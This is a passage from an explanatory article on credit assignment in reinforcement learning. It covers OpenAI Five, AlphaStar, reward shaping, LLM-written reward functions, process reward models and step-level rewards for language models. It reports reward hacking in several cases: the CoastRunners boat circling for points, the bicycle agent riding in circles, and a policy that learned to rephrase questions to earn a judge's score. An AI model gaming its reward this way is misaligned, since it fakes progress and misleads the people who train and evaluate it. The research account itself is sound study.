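| 3 minutes | 3.6% | 0.00003% |
| 6 minutes | 19% | 0.06% |
| 14 minutes | 49% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 85% | 47% |

With a horizon of three minutes, the final result carries almost no weight for most of the game, so the agent learned from other rewards instead. Team members who knew Dota chose these rewards at the start of the project and hardly changed them afterwards. A hero lost a point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. The team earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points for destroying a tower, 6 for destroying a barracks, and 5 for winning the game. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes played, because heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late in the game would otherwise have far outweighed early ones. Early in training, heroes shared only part of their rewards, so that each got a clearer signal about its own fighting. They shared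 more as training went on.

Direct feedback on an action covered an even shorter period than the discount implies. OpenAI used generalised advantage estimation with λ set to 0.95, so an unexpected result eight seconds after an action had less than 5% of its full weight when the action was evaluated. Effects that took longer to appear had to be credited to the action through the value function.

The value function also saved calendar time. A game could take up to two hours, and in an early version of the system the machines played whole games before sending any data. The data could be several hours old by the time it was used for training, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final version, the machines sent a segment every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and training used a value estimate in place of the rest of the game.

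A network trained this way could predict the result of a game long before it ended. Berner and colleagues had the network predict the probability of winning. They trained it on the true result in a game's last segment and on its own later prediction in every other segment. Information about the result therefore had to travel back through about 80 segments rather than 20,000 single steps. In OpenAI Five's first game against Team OG, the reigning world champions, the predicted probability of winning reached 95% after about 18 minutes, and OpenAI Five won after 38.

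It also won the second game, on 13 April 2019, and became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The compute figure covers only the updates to the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. OpenAI then let the public play, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though the human players abandoned more than 3,000 of the games it won.

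### Lengthening the horizon, and removing the extra rewards

To measure how much the three-minute horizon limited performance, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with it and continued the training at several different horizons. The agent's win rate against the original rose with longer horizons, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains diminished towards the top of the range.

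The agent had therefore been missing something with a three-minute horizon, and the training method could assign credit over longer spans once the agent was good. But the test compares the agent with an earlier version of itself, and the test started from a network that already played well. Berner and colleagues did not expect a beginner to benefit from long-range planning.

A second full run is stronger evidence for short horizons. After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent called Rerun from scratch on the final version of the game, with a horizon that started at three minutes and rose only to six. Training took 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of the original total. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had beaten the champions, so the 14-minute horizon was evidently unnecessary for play at that level.

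However, Rerun still used the hand-written rewards. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the result of the game and set the horizon to an hour. The agent still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, which surprised them. It reached 155 on their skill scale, where random play scores 0, the hand-coded opponent about 105 and the version that beat the champions 254. A side that scores about 8 points higher than its opponent wins 80% of the time. The agent needed much more experience than one with the usual rewards. It played the opening badly but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, where one would expect a late reward to help most.

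### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an economy and an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave the agent a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Unlike OpenAI, they wanted the training target to be exactly the probability of winning.

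The value function therefore had to supply earlier feedback. AlphaStar updated its value estimates with TD(λ), and its policy with a method that limits the influence of actions the current policy would be unlikely to take. It also used a new rule, the upgoing policy update, which uses what actually happened next when the agent did better than expected, but substitutes the value estimate when an action looks worse than average, so that a later blunder doesn't count against the good moves before it.

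Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. Agents trained with the policy method alone won 49% of games. Adding TD(λ) raised the win rate to 73%, and adding the upgoing rule raised it to 82%. The value function's inputs made a bigger difference. During training, they included the opponent's hidden units as well as the agent's own units. Leaving out the opponent's units cut the win rate from 82% to 22%, so accurate value estimates mattered a great deal.

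AlphaStar also began by imitating human play, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone produced an agent rated above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the agent's choices close to the imitator's, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow the order in which a player in one of the recorded games had constructed buildings and units. The main reward came only at the end of the game, but these extra rewards came earlier.

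To measure how much the human data helped, the team trained agents with different amounts of it, on one map and with one of the game's three races. The ratings below are Elo ratings, where a larger gap means the higher-rated agent wins more often.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
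| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without human data produced an agent rated below the easiest opponent built into the game, which has a rating of 418. A program that never acts has a rating of 0. Training the imitator further with reinforcement learning, without keeping it close to human play, raised its rating by only 84 points. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play while it trained.

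Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Random experiments are very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable steps needed to build an air force and use it well. An agent can learn from recordings of human games that the strategy exists and how to carry it out. The test allowed each agent 10 billion steps, so it doesn't rule out that an agent would have found such strategies unaided in a much longer run.

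The final version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent played for roughly 1,000 to 2,200 years, calculated from the stated processing speed. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its opponents didn't know they were playing it, and the evaluation didn't measure how well people could exploit its habits in repeated games.

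### What did the long-range work

OpenAI Five is better evidence than AlphaStar that short horizons are enough for long games. Rerun surpassed the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions, with a horizon of at most six minutes in a 45-minute game. AlphaStar had no discount, so its success is not evidence of how short a discount horizon can be.

Cotra's formula gives a rough check on this. It estimates that a network of OpenAI Five's size (159 million parameters) needs about 6 billion data points to train. Rerun's batch sizes and number of updates imply about 7,400 years of play, counting each team's side of a game separately. That is about 40 seconds of play per data point, or just over three minutes if each of the five heroes' experience counts separately. Both are far shorter than a game, but the formula's constants are uncertain enough to change both by a factor of ten.

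A short discount horizon worked, though, because the rewards within it reflected human knowledge of what wins games. Gold is useful at minute five because of what it will buy at minute thirty, and the people who chose the rewards knew that. They also used hand-written scripts for some decisions with slow effects, namely which items heroes bought and which abilities they improved, and the agent played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. AlphaStar learned to make such economic decisions itself, but from nearly a million examples of how people made them.

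It is harder to show that fast fighting made up for weak strategy. All five losses that Berner and colleagues list against strong human teams lasted more than 35 minutes, and most of the wins were shorter. This fits their description of the early agent, which sought big fights from the start, won quickly if they went well, and could not recover if they didn't. But an agent that usually wins fights will tend to have long games only when something has gone wrong. All five losses also date from August 2018, and later versions won three games of more than 35 minutes, including the first against OG. OpenAI Five did have advantages in perception, since it received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map. However, its average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was only slightly faster than a typical person's.

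StarCraft provides a more direct test, because Vinyals and colleagues varied how fast AlphaStar could act. Halving the permitted rate lowered its rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered it to 1,392, possibly because the agent then refined small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. Speed therefore doesn't explain AlphaStar's strength, though precision may explain some of it. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, described AlphaStar's control as excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve.

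Both systems also learned by playing against copies of themselves, an aid that most long jobs lack. Such an agent wins about half its games at every level of skill, so each result stays as informative as a win-or-lose result can be. This probably helps explain why the Dota agent could learn from the final result alone. Self-play wasn't enough in StarCraft, where the agent trained without human data also played against itself and its past versions but still failed to find strategies that need many coordinated steps to work.

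The extra supports seem to have reduced the experience needed to learn Dota without being strictly necessary, while in StarCraft they seem closer to necessary. We don't know how large the reduction was at championship level, because OpenAI tried the win-only reward only at small scale.

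## Adding intermediate rewards by hand

The gold and tower rewards helped OpenAI Five learn Dota 2, but an agent can learn to collect such rewards in ways that make it less likely to win. Adding intermediate rewards is called *reward shaping*, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to do it without changing which policy is best.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Their method gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher the more promising the situation is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its normal reward,

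bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving somewhere more promising and pays for moving back. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore shift the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

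*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of five positions, the last of which is the goal. Each step loses one point, except that the step into the goal earns 100. Rewards are not discounted. If we add 3 points for every step right before the last one, to encourage the bicycle toward the goal, a step right and a step back earn a total of one point, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If we instead give the five positions potentials of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9, each step right before the last one still earns 3 extra points, but each step left loses an extra 3.

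The last column of the table uses each position's true value as its potential. The true value is the number of points the bicycle can still earn from that position by going straight to the goal.

| Movement | No bonus | 3 points per step right | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9, 9 | Potentials 97, 98, 99, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One step left | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
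| Step into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One step right and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Whole route to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 | 0 |

With either set of potentials, going back and forth costs 2 points, exactly as it does without a bonus.

The cancellation fails if the trainer stops episodes early. A bicycle stopped at the fourth position would keep 9 points from the first set of potentials, while one stopped at the start would keep none. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that practical training usually limits episode length, which biases the result.

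### When one step of feedback is enough

With the true values as potentials, every step towards the goal earns 0 and every step away earns −2, so an agent that considers only its next reward will ride the bicycle straight to the goal. In any task, if Φ is the true value under the best policy, the shaped reward averages zero for the best action in each situation and less than zero for any worse one. The feedback horizon therefore falls to a single step, however long the task is. The shaped reward is then the same quantity as the TD error, except that the values in it are correct from the start.

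But the learner was trying to find those values, and anyone who could write them down would already know the best action in every situation. Writing them down for the corridor requires only the distance to the goal, but for a company it would require a reliable estimate of how much each decision changes the company's prospects. Shaping therefore replaces experience with prior knowledge, and the quality of that knowledge limits how much experience it can save.

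Intermediate rewards can help even when they are based on rough knowledge. In one of their tests, Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. It left out the details of the random moves but still sped up learning.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that such a bonus does the same job as better starting estimates. The proof concerns *Q-learning*, a form of TD learning that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action a in each situation s. With the bonus, the error that drives each update is

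r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A second learner gets no bonus, but its estimates all start higher by Φ(s). When it computes its error, its estimate for the next situation adds an extra γΦ(s′) and its estimate for the current one subtracts an extra Φ(s), so its error is the same as the first learner's. After the same experience, the two learners' estimates still differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a situation, so both learners rank the actions identically.

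The equivalence requires both learners to learn from the same experience, a condition that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. Starting values are also harder to set in a neural network than in a table, so a bonus may still be the more practical way to supply the knowledge.

Starting estimates matter even when the potentials are perfect. In the corridor, suppose every estimate starts at zero and the bicycle always takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimate for going right stays at zero, while the estimate for going left drops below zero once the bicycle tries it, so the bicycle makes at most three wrong moves before it has learned the route. Without good potentials, if estimates start too low, the time to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based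 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on a 25-by-25 grid, the speed of learning depended on the starting estimates even with the true values as potentials.

### How much experience shaping saves

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines the *reward horizon* as the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. Its algorithm tries every course of action over that many steps, in each situation that the best policy is likely to reach. With two actions and no randomness, a horizon of 3 means 8 courses of action to compare, and a horizon of 10 means 1,024. Learning time therefore grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but it doesn't depend on how many other situations exist. This holds only if chance doesn't hide the differences between courses of action.

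They also ran an experiment with ordinary Q-learning, in which a simulated two-legged machine learned to walk in episodes of about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and gave it after every action, or gave its average after every 5 or 15 actions. The machine took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres with a reward after every action, 2,700 with one every 5 actions and 4,500 with one every 15. Without shaping, it took 7,000.

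The three shaped runs used the same human knowledge, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of delay. Making the wait 15 times as long roughly tripled the experience needed, a substantial increase but much less than the fifteenfold one that a strict multiplier like Cotra's would imply. Comparing them with the unshaped run doesn't isolate delay, because the shaped runs had both earlier feedback and extra knowledge about how to walk.

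*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) studies a different way to speed up learning, which is to avoid exploring places that can't be worth visiting. The algorithm is given a rough value for every situation and a factor β, such that the true value is never more than β times the rough one. If a corridor has a rough value of 0.2 and β is 1.5, its true value is at most 0.3. An agent that can get 0.5 elsewhere can soon stop entering that corridor, and so skip everything reachable only through it. Gupta and colleagues proved that the amount of trial and error needed then depends mainly on the number of situations left over, rather than on the total.

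The saving was large in a maze where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, because the hints ruled out the other half. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. The result is limited evidence for hand-written rewards because the algorithm uses the hints to cap its value estimates and direct its exploration, instead of adding them to the reward. It is also limited because the experiments made the hints by randomly distorting the true values, which nobody has for a new task.

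### Rewards that don't cancel

Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use bonuses that cancel out. They usually reward whatever looks like progress, and the agent sometimes finds a way to earn the reward without making progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it rode towards the goal. A bonus based on potentials would have taken that reward back as the agent rode away.

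OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a better-known case, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Its agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets again each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that wasn't based on potentials. For the reward to cancel out over each loop, the game would have to take the points back whenever a target reappeared. Winning the race would also need its own reward, since shaping preserves whatever goal the original reward describes.

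Even when the bonuses cancel, a terrible potential can waste exploration and slow learning, according to slides from Brown University (2024). The best policy stays the same, but an agent may run out of training long before it finds that policy.

### Reward functions written by language models

Much of the knowledge used in shaping is common sense, such as knowing that you need a key to open a locked door. Language models have a lot of this knowledge and can write it as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for agents in simple grid worlds. The model wrote the function once in one version, and in another revised it up to three times after short training runs, using measurements and a list of common mistakes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

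| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Get through a locked corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Shaping raised the success rate on the key-and-door task from near zero to nearly 100%, but lowered it on the last two tasks. Results also varied widely between runs. On the key-and-door task, the success rates of reward functions written once had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. One of them gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent went in circles, as the bicycle had in 1998, and finished the task only about 5% of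 the time.

The list of mistakes seems to have mattered more than the chance to revise. When the model saw only its scores and a request to improve, it succeeded in the locked corridor 12% of the time. Adding the general list of mistakes, without saying which one the model had made, raised this to 71%. Wang and colleagues then gave the list and a full description of the environment to three models, including the larger Claude Opus 5, from the start. Revision no longer made a statistically reliable difference on either of the two tasks they tested. All the grid worlds provided facts such as the agent's position and what it was carrying, so the model could easily define rewards for subgoals.

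The rewards from Haiku's functions did not have to cancel out. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a potential. It divided a robot-arm task into subtasks and wrote code to measure progress through them. Training used this measure as Φ and added a separate reward for success. On difficult tasks such as picking an object out of a hole, the agent succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

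They also tried using the progress measure directly as a reward. Success rose at first and then fell, even as the total reward kept rising. A likely reason is that this rewards an agent for lingering. An agent that waits at 90% progress earns 0.9 points per step if progress is the reward, but loses 0.009 points per step if progress is the potential and γ is 0.99.

These results suggest that language models can take over much of the reward writing where progress is easy to describe and measure, but they don't show that a model can write a good potential for a task whose stages nobody understands well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra component of a reward gives the agent something new to exploit. It adds that simple final rewards leave room for strategies no designer would have thought to reward, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo.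 Step rewards that a model learns from data, rather than writes as code, can also be exploited.

### Starting near the goal

A trainer can also bring the reward closer without adding a new one, by starting episodes near the goal. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses, and one wrong press ends the attempt. An agent that presses at random opens it about once in a million attempts. If it starts one press from the end, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last button. The trainer then moves the start back one press at a time, so each stage adds only one new choice. At about two attempts per stage, the agent finds the whole sequence in around 40 attempts.

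This is a *reverse curriculum*. It resembles the lengthening chains of mathematics problems that Motwani and colleagues used, except that the agent starts with the last part of a long task instead of a complete short one. The reward stays the same, so the agent has no new bonus to exploit. The trainer also needs to know less than they would to design a good potential, because one successful attempt supplies all the starting points and nobody has to assign values to them.

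However, like VinePPO, the method works only where the trainer can restart the agent partway through a task. Attempts in the later stages also last almost as long as the whole task. If each stage takes the same number of attempts, the average attempt is about half as long as the whole task, so nearly all the saving comes from needing fewer attempts.

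## Step-by-step rewards for language models

Writing a reward by hand requires describing in advance what counts as progress, which is hard for a half-finished proof or computer program. Researchers can instead train a second language model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step of an answer. An *outcome reward model* scores only the finished answer, and trainers don't need one when a simple program can check the result.

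### Two ways to score a step

The direct way to get step-by-step rewards is to have people grade each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition mathematics problems, one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers then trained a judge to predict these labels, using about 800,000 of them from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The judge's score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is right, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

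To compare the two kinds of supervision fairly, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller judges on identical sets of solutions, labelled by the large process judge instead of by people. Process supervision beat outcome supervision at every data size from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. They also estimated that process supervision was about 2.6 times as data-efficient when most of the solutions chosen for labelling were wrong but convincing. On recent science and mathematics exams, the large process judge picked a correct solution from 100 candidates for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the large outcome judge.

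That was strong early evidence for step rewards, but the experiment measured how well a judge chooses among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on the judge's scores, so we can't tell from the experiment how much experience such training would save.

The other way to score a step is to sample completions from it, rather than ask people, and measure the share that turn out correct. VinePPO does this during training. A process reward model learns to predict that share from examples collected beforehand, so the sampling doesn't have to be repeated for every new answer. Its score doesn't mean the same thing as a human label of correctness, because a correct step may bring the answer no closer.

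### DeepSeek's objections, and what has changed

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason from rewards for outcomes that fixed rules could check. Its developers had tried process reward models early on but gave them up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought that using a model as the judge would inevitably lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to earn a high score without doing the task well, and that retraining the judge would complicate the whole process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that such a judge becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

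The first two objections are now much weaker. An agent works in turns, each ending in an action such as a click or a search, so its steps have natural boundaries. Other signals score single tokens and need no boundaries. Many newer methods also estimate how a step changes the chance of success, without deciding whether the step is correct. According to *RLCSD* (2026), the developers of the language model MiMo-V2-Flash combined token-level feedback from a teacher model with outcome rewards at industrial scale. Reward hacking is still a problem for learned judges, and newer experiments have raised a further objection about the computation needed to produce the signal.

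### What a final score hides

How much a learner loses by seeing only the final score depends largely on how the steps combine. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the score is a sum, as in the button task, a learner can recover usable step rewards from a set of recorded attempts and their totals. It finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, then learns as if it had observed those rewards. Errors in the estimated rewards for two steps can cancel out in one total, but attempts that pass through the same state combine different beginnings with different endings, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. The learner needs more attempts than it would with real step rewards, but only by a factor that grows as a fixed power of T, the number of steps.

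This guarantee requires good coverage, meaning that the recordings contain each action a good policy would take, in each state, reasonably often. Jia and colleagues proved that this is enough, even if the recordings rarely contain a good complete sequence. If the recorded actions were chosen at random from two options at each of 20 steps, the best action would appear at any given step half the time, but the best complete sequence would appear only about once in a million attempts. For a language model, though, the state is usually all the text so far, so covering the last state means covering the whole sequence. The guarantee can then require an impossible amount of data, and so can the corresponding guarantee for step rewards.

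Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that a learner that sees only total rewards needs a number of attempts proportional to T⁴/ε² in the worst case. Here T is the number of steps, each step's reward can be as high as 1, and ε is the acceptable loss of return. The known minimum with step rewards is proportional to T³/ε². Their hard example is a chain with one state per step and two actions, so exploration and unknown rules can't explain the extra factor of T, which comes entirely from merging T rewards into one number. In the button task, the same loss of information raised the number of episodes from two to about 4,000. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar increase for a learner that explores for itself. With good coverage, their algorithm needs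 at most about T times as many attempts as one that sees step rewards.

A learner may need far more attempts when success requires every step to be right. Ren and Xie proved that, for a task of T steps, it may need at least 2^(T−2) recorded attempts to get reasonably close to the best policy. That is about 260,000 attempts for 20 steps and 270 million for 30. The 20-press lock has this structure because it stays shut until every press is right, whereas a sum rises whenever one step improves. If a lamp lit up after each correct press, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

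Chen and colleagues also found an exponential gap, but it doesn't come from the length of the task, since their problems have only two steps. The reward depends on d features of the situation and action. A learner that sees a separate reward for each step needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to d², while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. The step rewards have a simple structure that makes them easy to learn, and adding them together hides it. Their guarantee for outcome rewards doesn't help here, because it is only useful when coverage is good.

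These results suggest that the saving from step rewards could range from a factor of about T to an exponential factor. Real tasks are rarely as harsh as the lock. One error often ruins a proof, but a model can notice the error and fix it. Even without fixing errors, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes 36% of its attempts. The exponential result matters mainly for tasks that a model almost never completes.

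### Rewarding progress

Jia and colleagues also proved that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy leaves the best policy unchanged, as a shaping bonus that cancels out does. A step's advantage is the change it makes to that policy's expected return. Rewarding a step by the chance of success after it, however, can change which policy is best. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy according to how likely a strong model was to succeed from each point. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, which scored well because the strong model could still solve the problem from there.

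Setlur and colleagues reward progress instead, as measured by a second model they call the *prover*. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the chance of solving a problem in one try from 5% to 10%. For a prover that gets four tries, the chance rises from 19% to 34%, which is a clearer signal. A prover that gets 100 tries will almost certainly succeed either way, so its results don't distinguish a good step from a useless one. In their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover both for itself and for a 9-billion-parameter model.

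In experiments on mathematics problems, adding progress rewards to an outcome reward model made policy training five to six times as sample-efficient as using the outcome model alone, and raised final accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. Earlier process rewards made from automatic labels had gained only 1 or 2 points.

Progress rewards reduce the number of answers needed during reinforcement learning, but labelling the judge's training data probably increases total computation for a single run of the size Setlur and colleagues used. They collected more than 300,000 partial solutions for each base model and sampled 20 completions from each one, or about six million completions. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model ran for 10,000 updates with a batch size of 32, which is about 320,000 answers. Even if progress rewards avoided five sixths of those answers, the labels took more than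 20 times as many completions as the training saved. The completions are shorter than full answers, and several training runs can share one judge, so the method could still reduce total computation in a large enough programme.

### Step rewards on an equal budget

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly counted the extra tokens that step rewards use and compared the method with ordinary GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit. In their main test, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they cut each answer at five places, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and credited each part as VinePPO does.

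After the same number of updates, the model trained with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with GRPO. But the extra completions made up 91% of the tokens it generated, so with the same token budget it made 50 updates, compared with GRPO's 584. The table shows the difference in accuracy from GRPO, in percentage points. For the comparison at equal training time, Singh and colleagues measured both models when the faster one had used up its token budget.

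| Source of step-level information | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four completions per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two completions per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One completion per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned value estimate, used to credit each part | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned value estimate, subtracted from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The gap is smaller when measured in training time, because completions can be generated in large batches and the model never has to train on them. The learned value estimates needed no extra completions, but fitting them added about a quarter to the training time. In another test, Singh and colleagues trained models with four kinds of step reward, each for as long as GRPO took to use its whole token budget. The best two scored 1.1 points below GRPO, and for one of them the difference was within the margin of error.

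These results seem to conflict with the training time that VinePPO saved compared with PPO. Singh and colleagues tested a method similar to VinePPO, and it was one of the two that finished 1.1 points behind. But the original VinePPO experiments started from models already fine-tuned for the task and used a different training recipe. The saving may depend on that recipe, and part of it may be due to how poorly PPO's value network worked.

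The experiments used small models and answers of at most 768 tokens, where a shared reward does the least harm. Step rewards could help more on long tasks, but finishing a long task many times from each step also takes more computation. Singh and colleagues saved tokens more reliably by training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time. This reached GRPO's final accuracy with 22% fewer tokens on the two models where it helped, but the advantage nearly disappeared when they gave GRPO a better learning rate.

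### Credit for an agent's turns

Step-by-step rewards should help more when an agent takes many turns. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn problem. The survey also describes an "echo trap", in which agents fall into repetitive behaviour because training can't distinguish useful actions from redundant ones. *LOGIGEN* (2026) points out that if an agent makes a mistake but corrects it and succeeds, a reward shared by all its actions also reinforces the mistake.

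Sampling extra attempts from every turn would require restarting the task from that turn, which *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) rules out for robots. GiGPO instead uses attempts the agent has already made. *TRCA* (2026) explains that GiGPO finds states that several attempts at the same task reached and compares what happened after each action taken there. If six attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of results, and the three that open the first item mostly succeed while the other three fail, GiGPO credits the choice to open the first item. Like TD learning, this works only when different attempts reach the same state.

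Such comparisons are noisy when few attempts share a state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the credit for a turn with the credit for the whole attempt, and gives the turn more weight when the model had assigned its response a relatively low probability. Unlike extra sampling, this adds almost no computation, because it reuses probabilities the model has already produced. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, the method had the highest average success rates among those compared, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But forecasters can't infer from a higher success rate how many attempts the method saves, or whether the saving grows with the length of the task.

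### Feedback on every token

*Implicit process rewards* give a finer signal without sampling completions. They come from a model trained only on whether finished answers are right. Each token's reward is the log of the probability this model gives it, minus the log of the probability from a reference model. This spreads a judgement about the whole answer over its tokens, but doesn't guarantee that the important tokens get the credit. In a check on a small model, Singh and colleagues found that updates from a simple signal of this kind were almost unrelated to the direction that would raise accuracy, scoring −0.01 on a correlation-like measure, compared with 0.84 for rewards from sampled completions. However, they used the signal only as a control, and the developers of implicit process rewards keep retraining the reward model on new outcomes and report gains.

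*On-policy distillation* uses a stronger model as a teacher. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 90%, the reward is about +0.6. The student gets feedback on every token, and the teacher only has to read the answer, which takes much less computation than writing new ones. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained. It can greatly reduce the computation needed to train later models, but it doesn't show how the first model with a given ability learned it, and forecasts of transformative AI are about that first model.

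A model can also act as its own teacher if it is given information it lacked while writing. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the model feedback on its attempt, such as an error message, and have it recompute the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Training then moves the model's predictions without the feedback towards these better-informed ones. The method learned from fewer samples and reached higher accuracy than strong outcome-only baselines in scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. An error message can contain much more information than the single bit in a pass-or-fail verdict, but it still arrives only after the program has run. The method therefore learns more from each attempt without making the attempt shorter.

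*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that these scores measure how extra information changes the model's predictions, while a token's credit should measure how changing that token would affect the result. The 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of all the credit and blame, although the scores were least informative about reasoning quality there. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that self-distillation alone explores too little and can collapse into a narrow range of answers.

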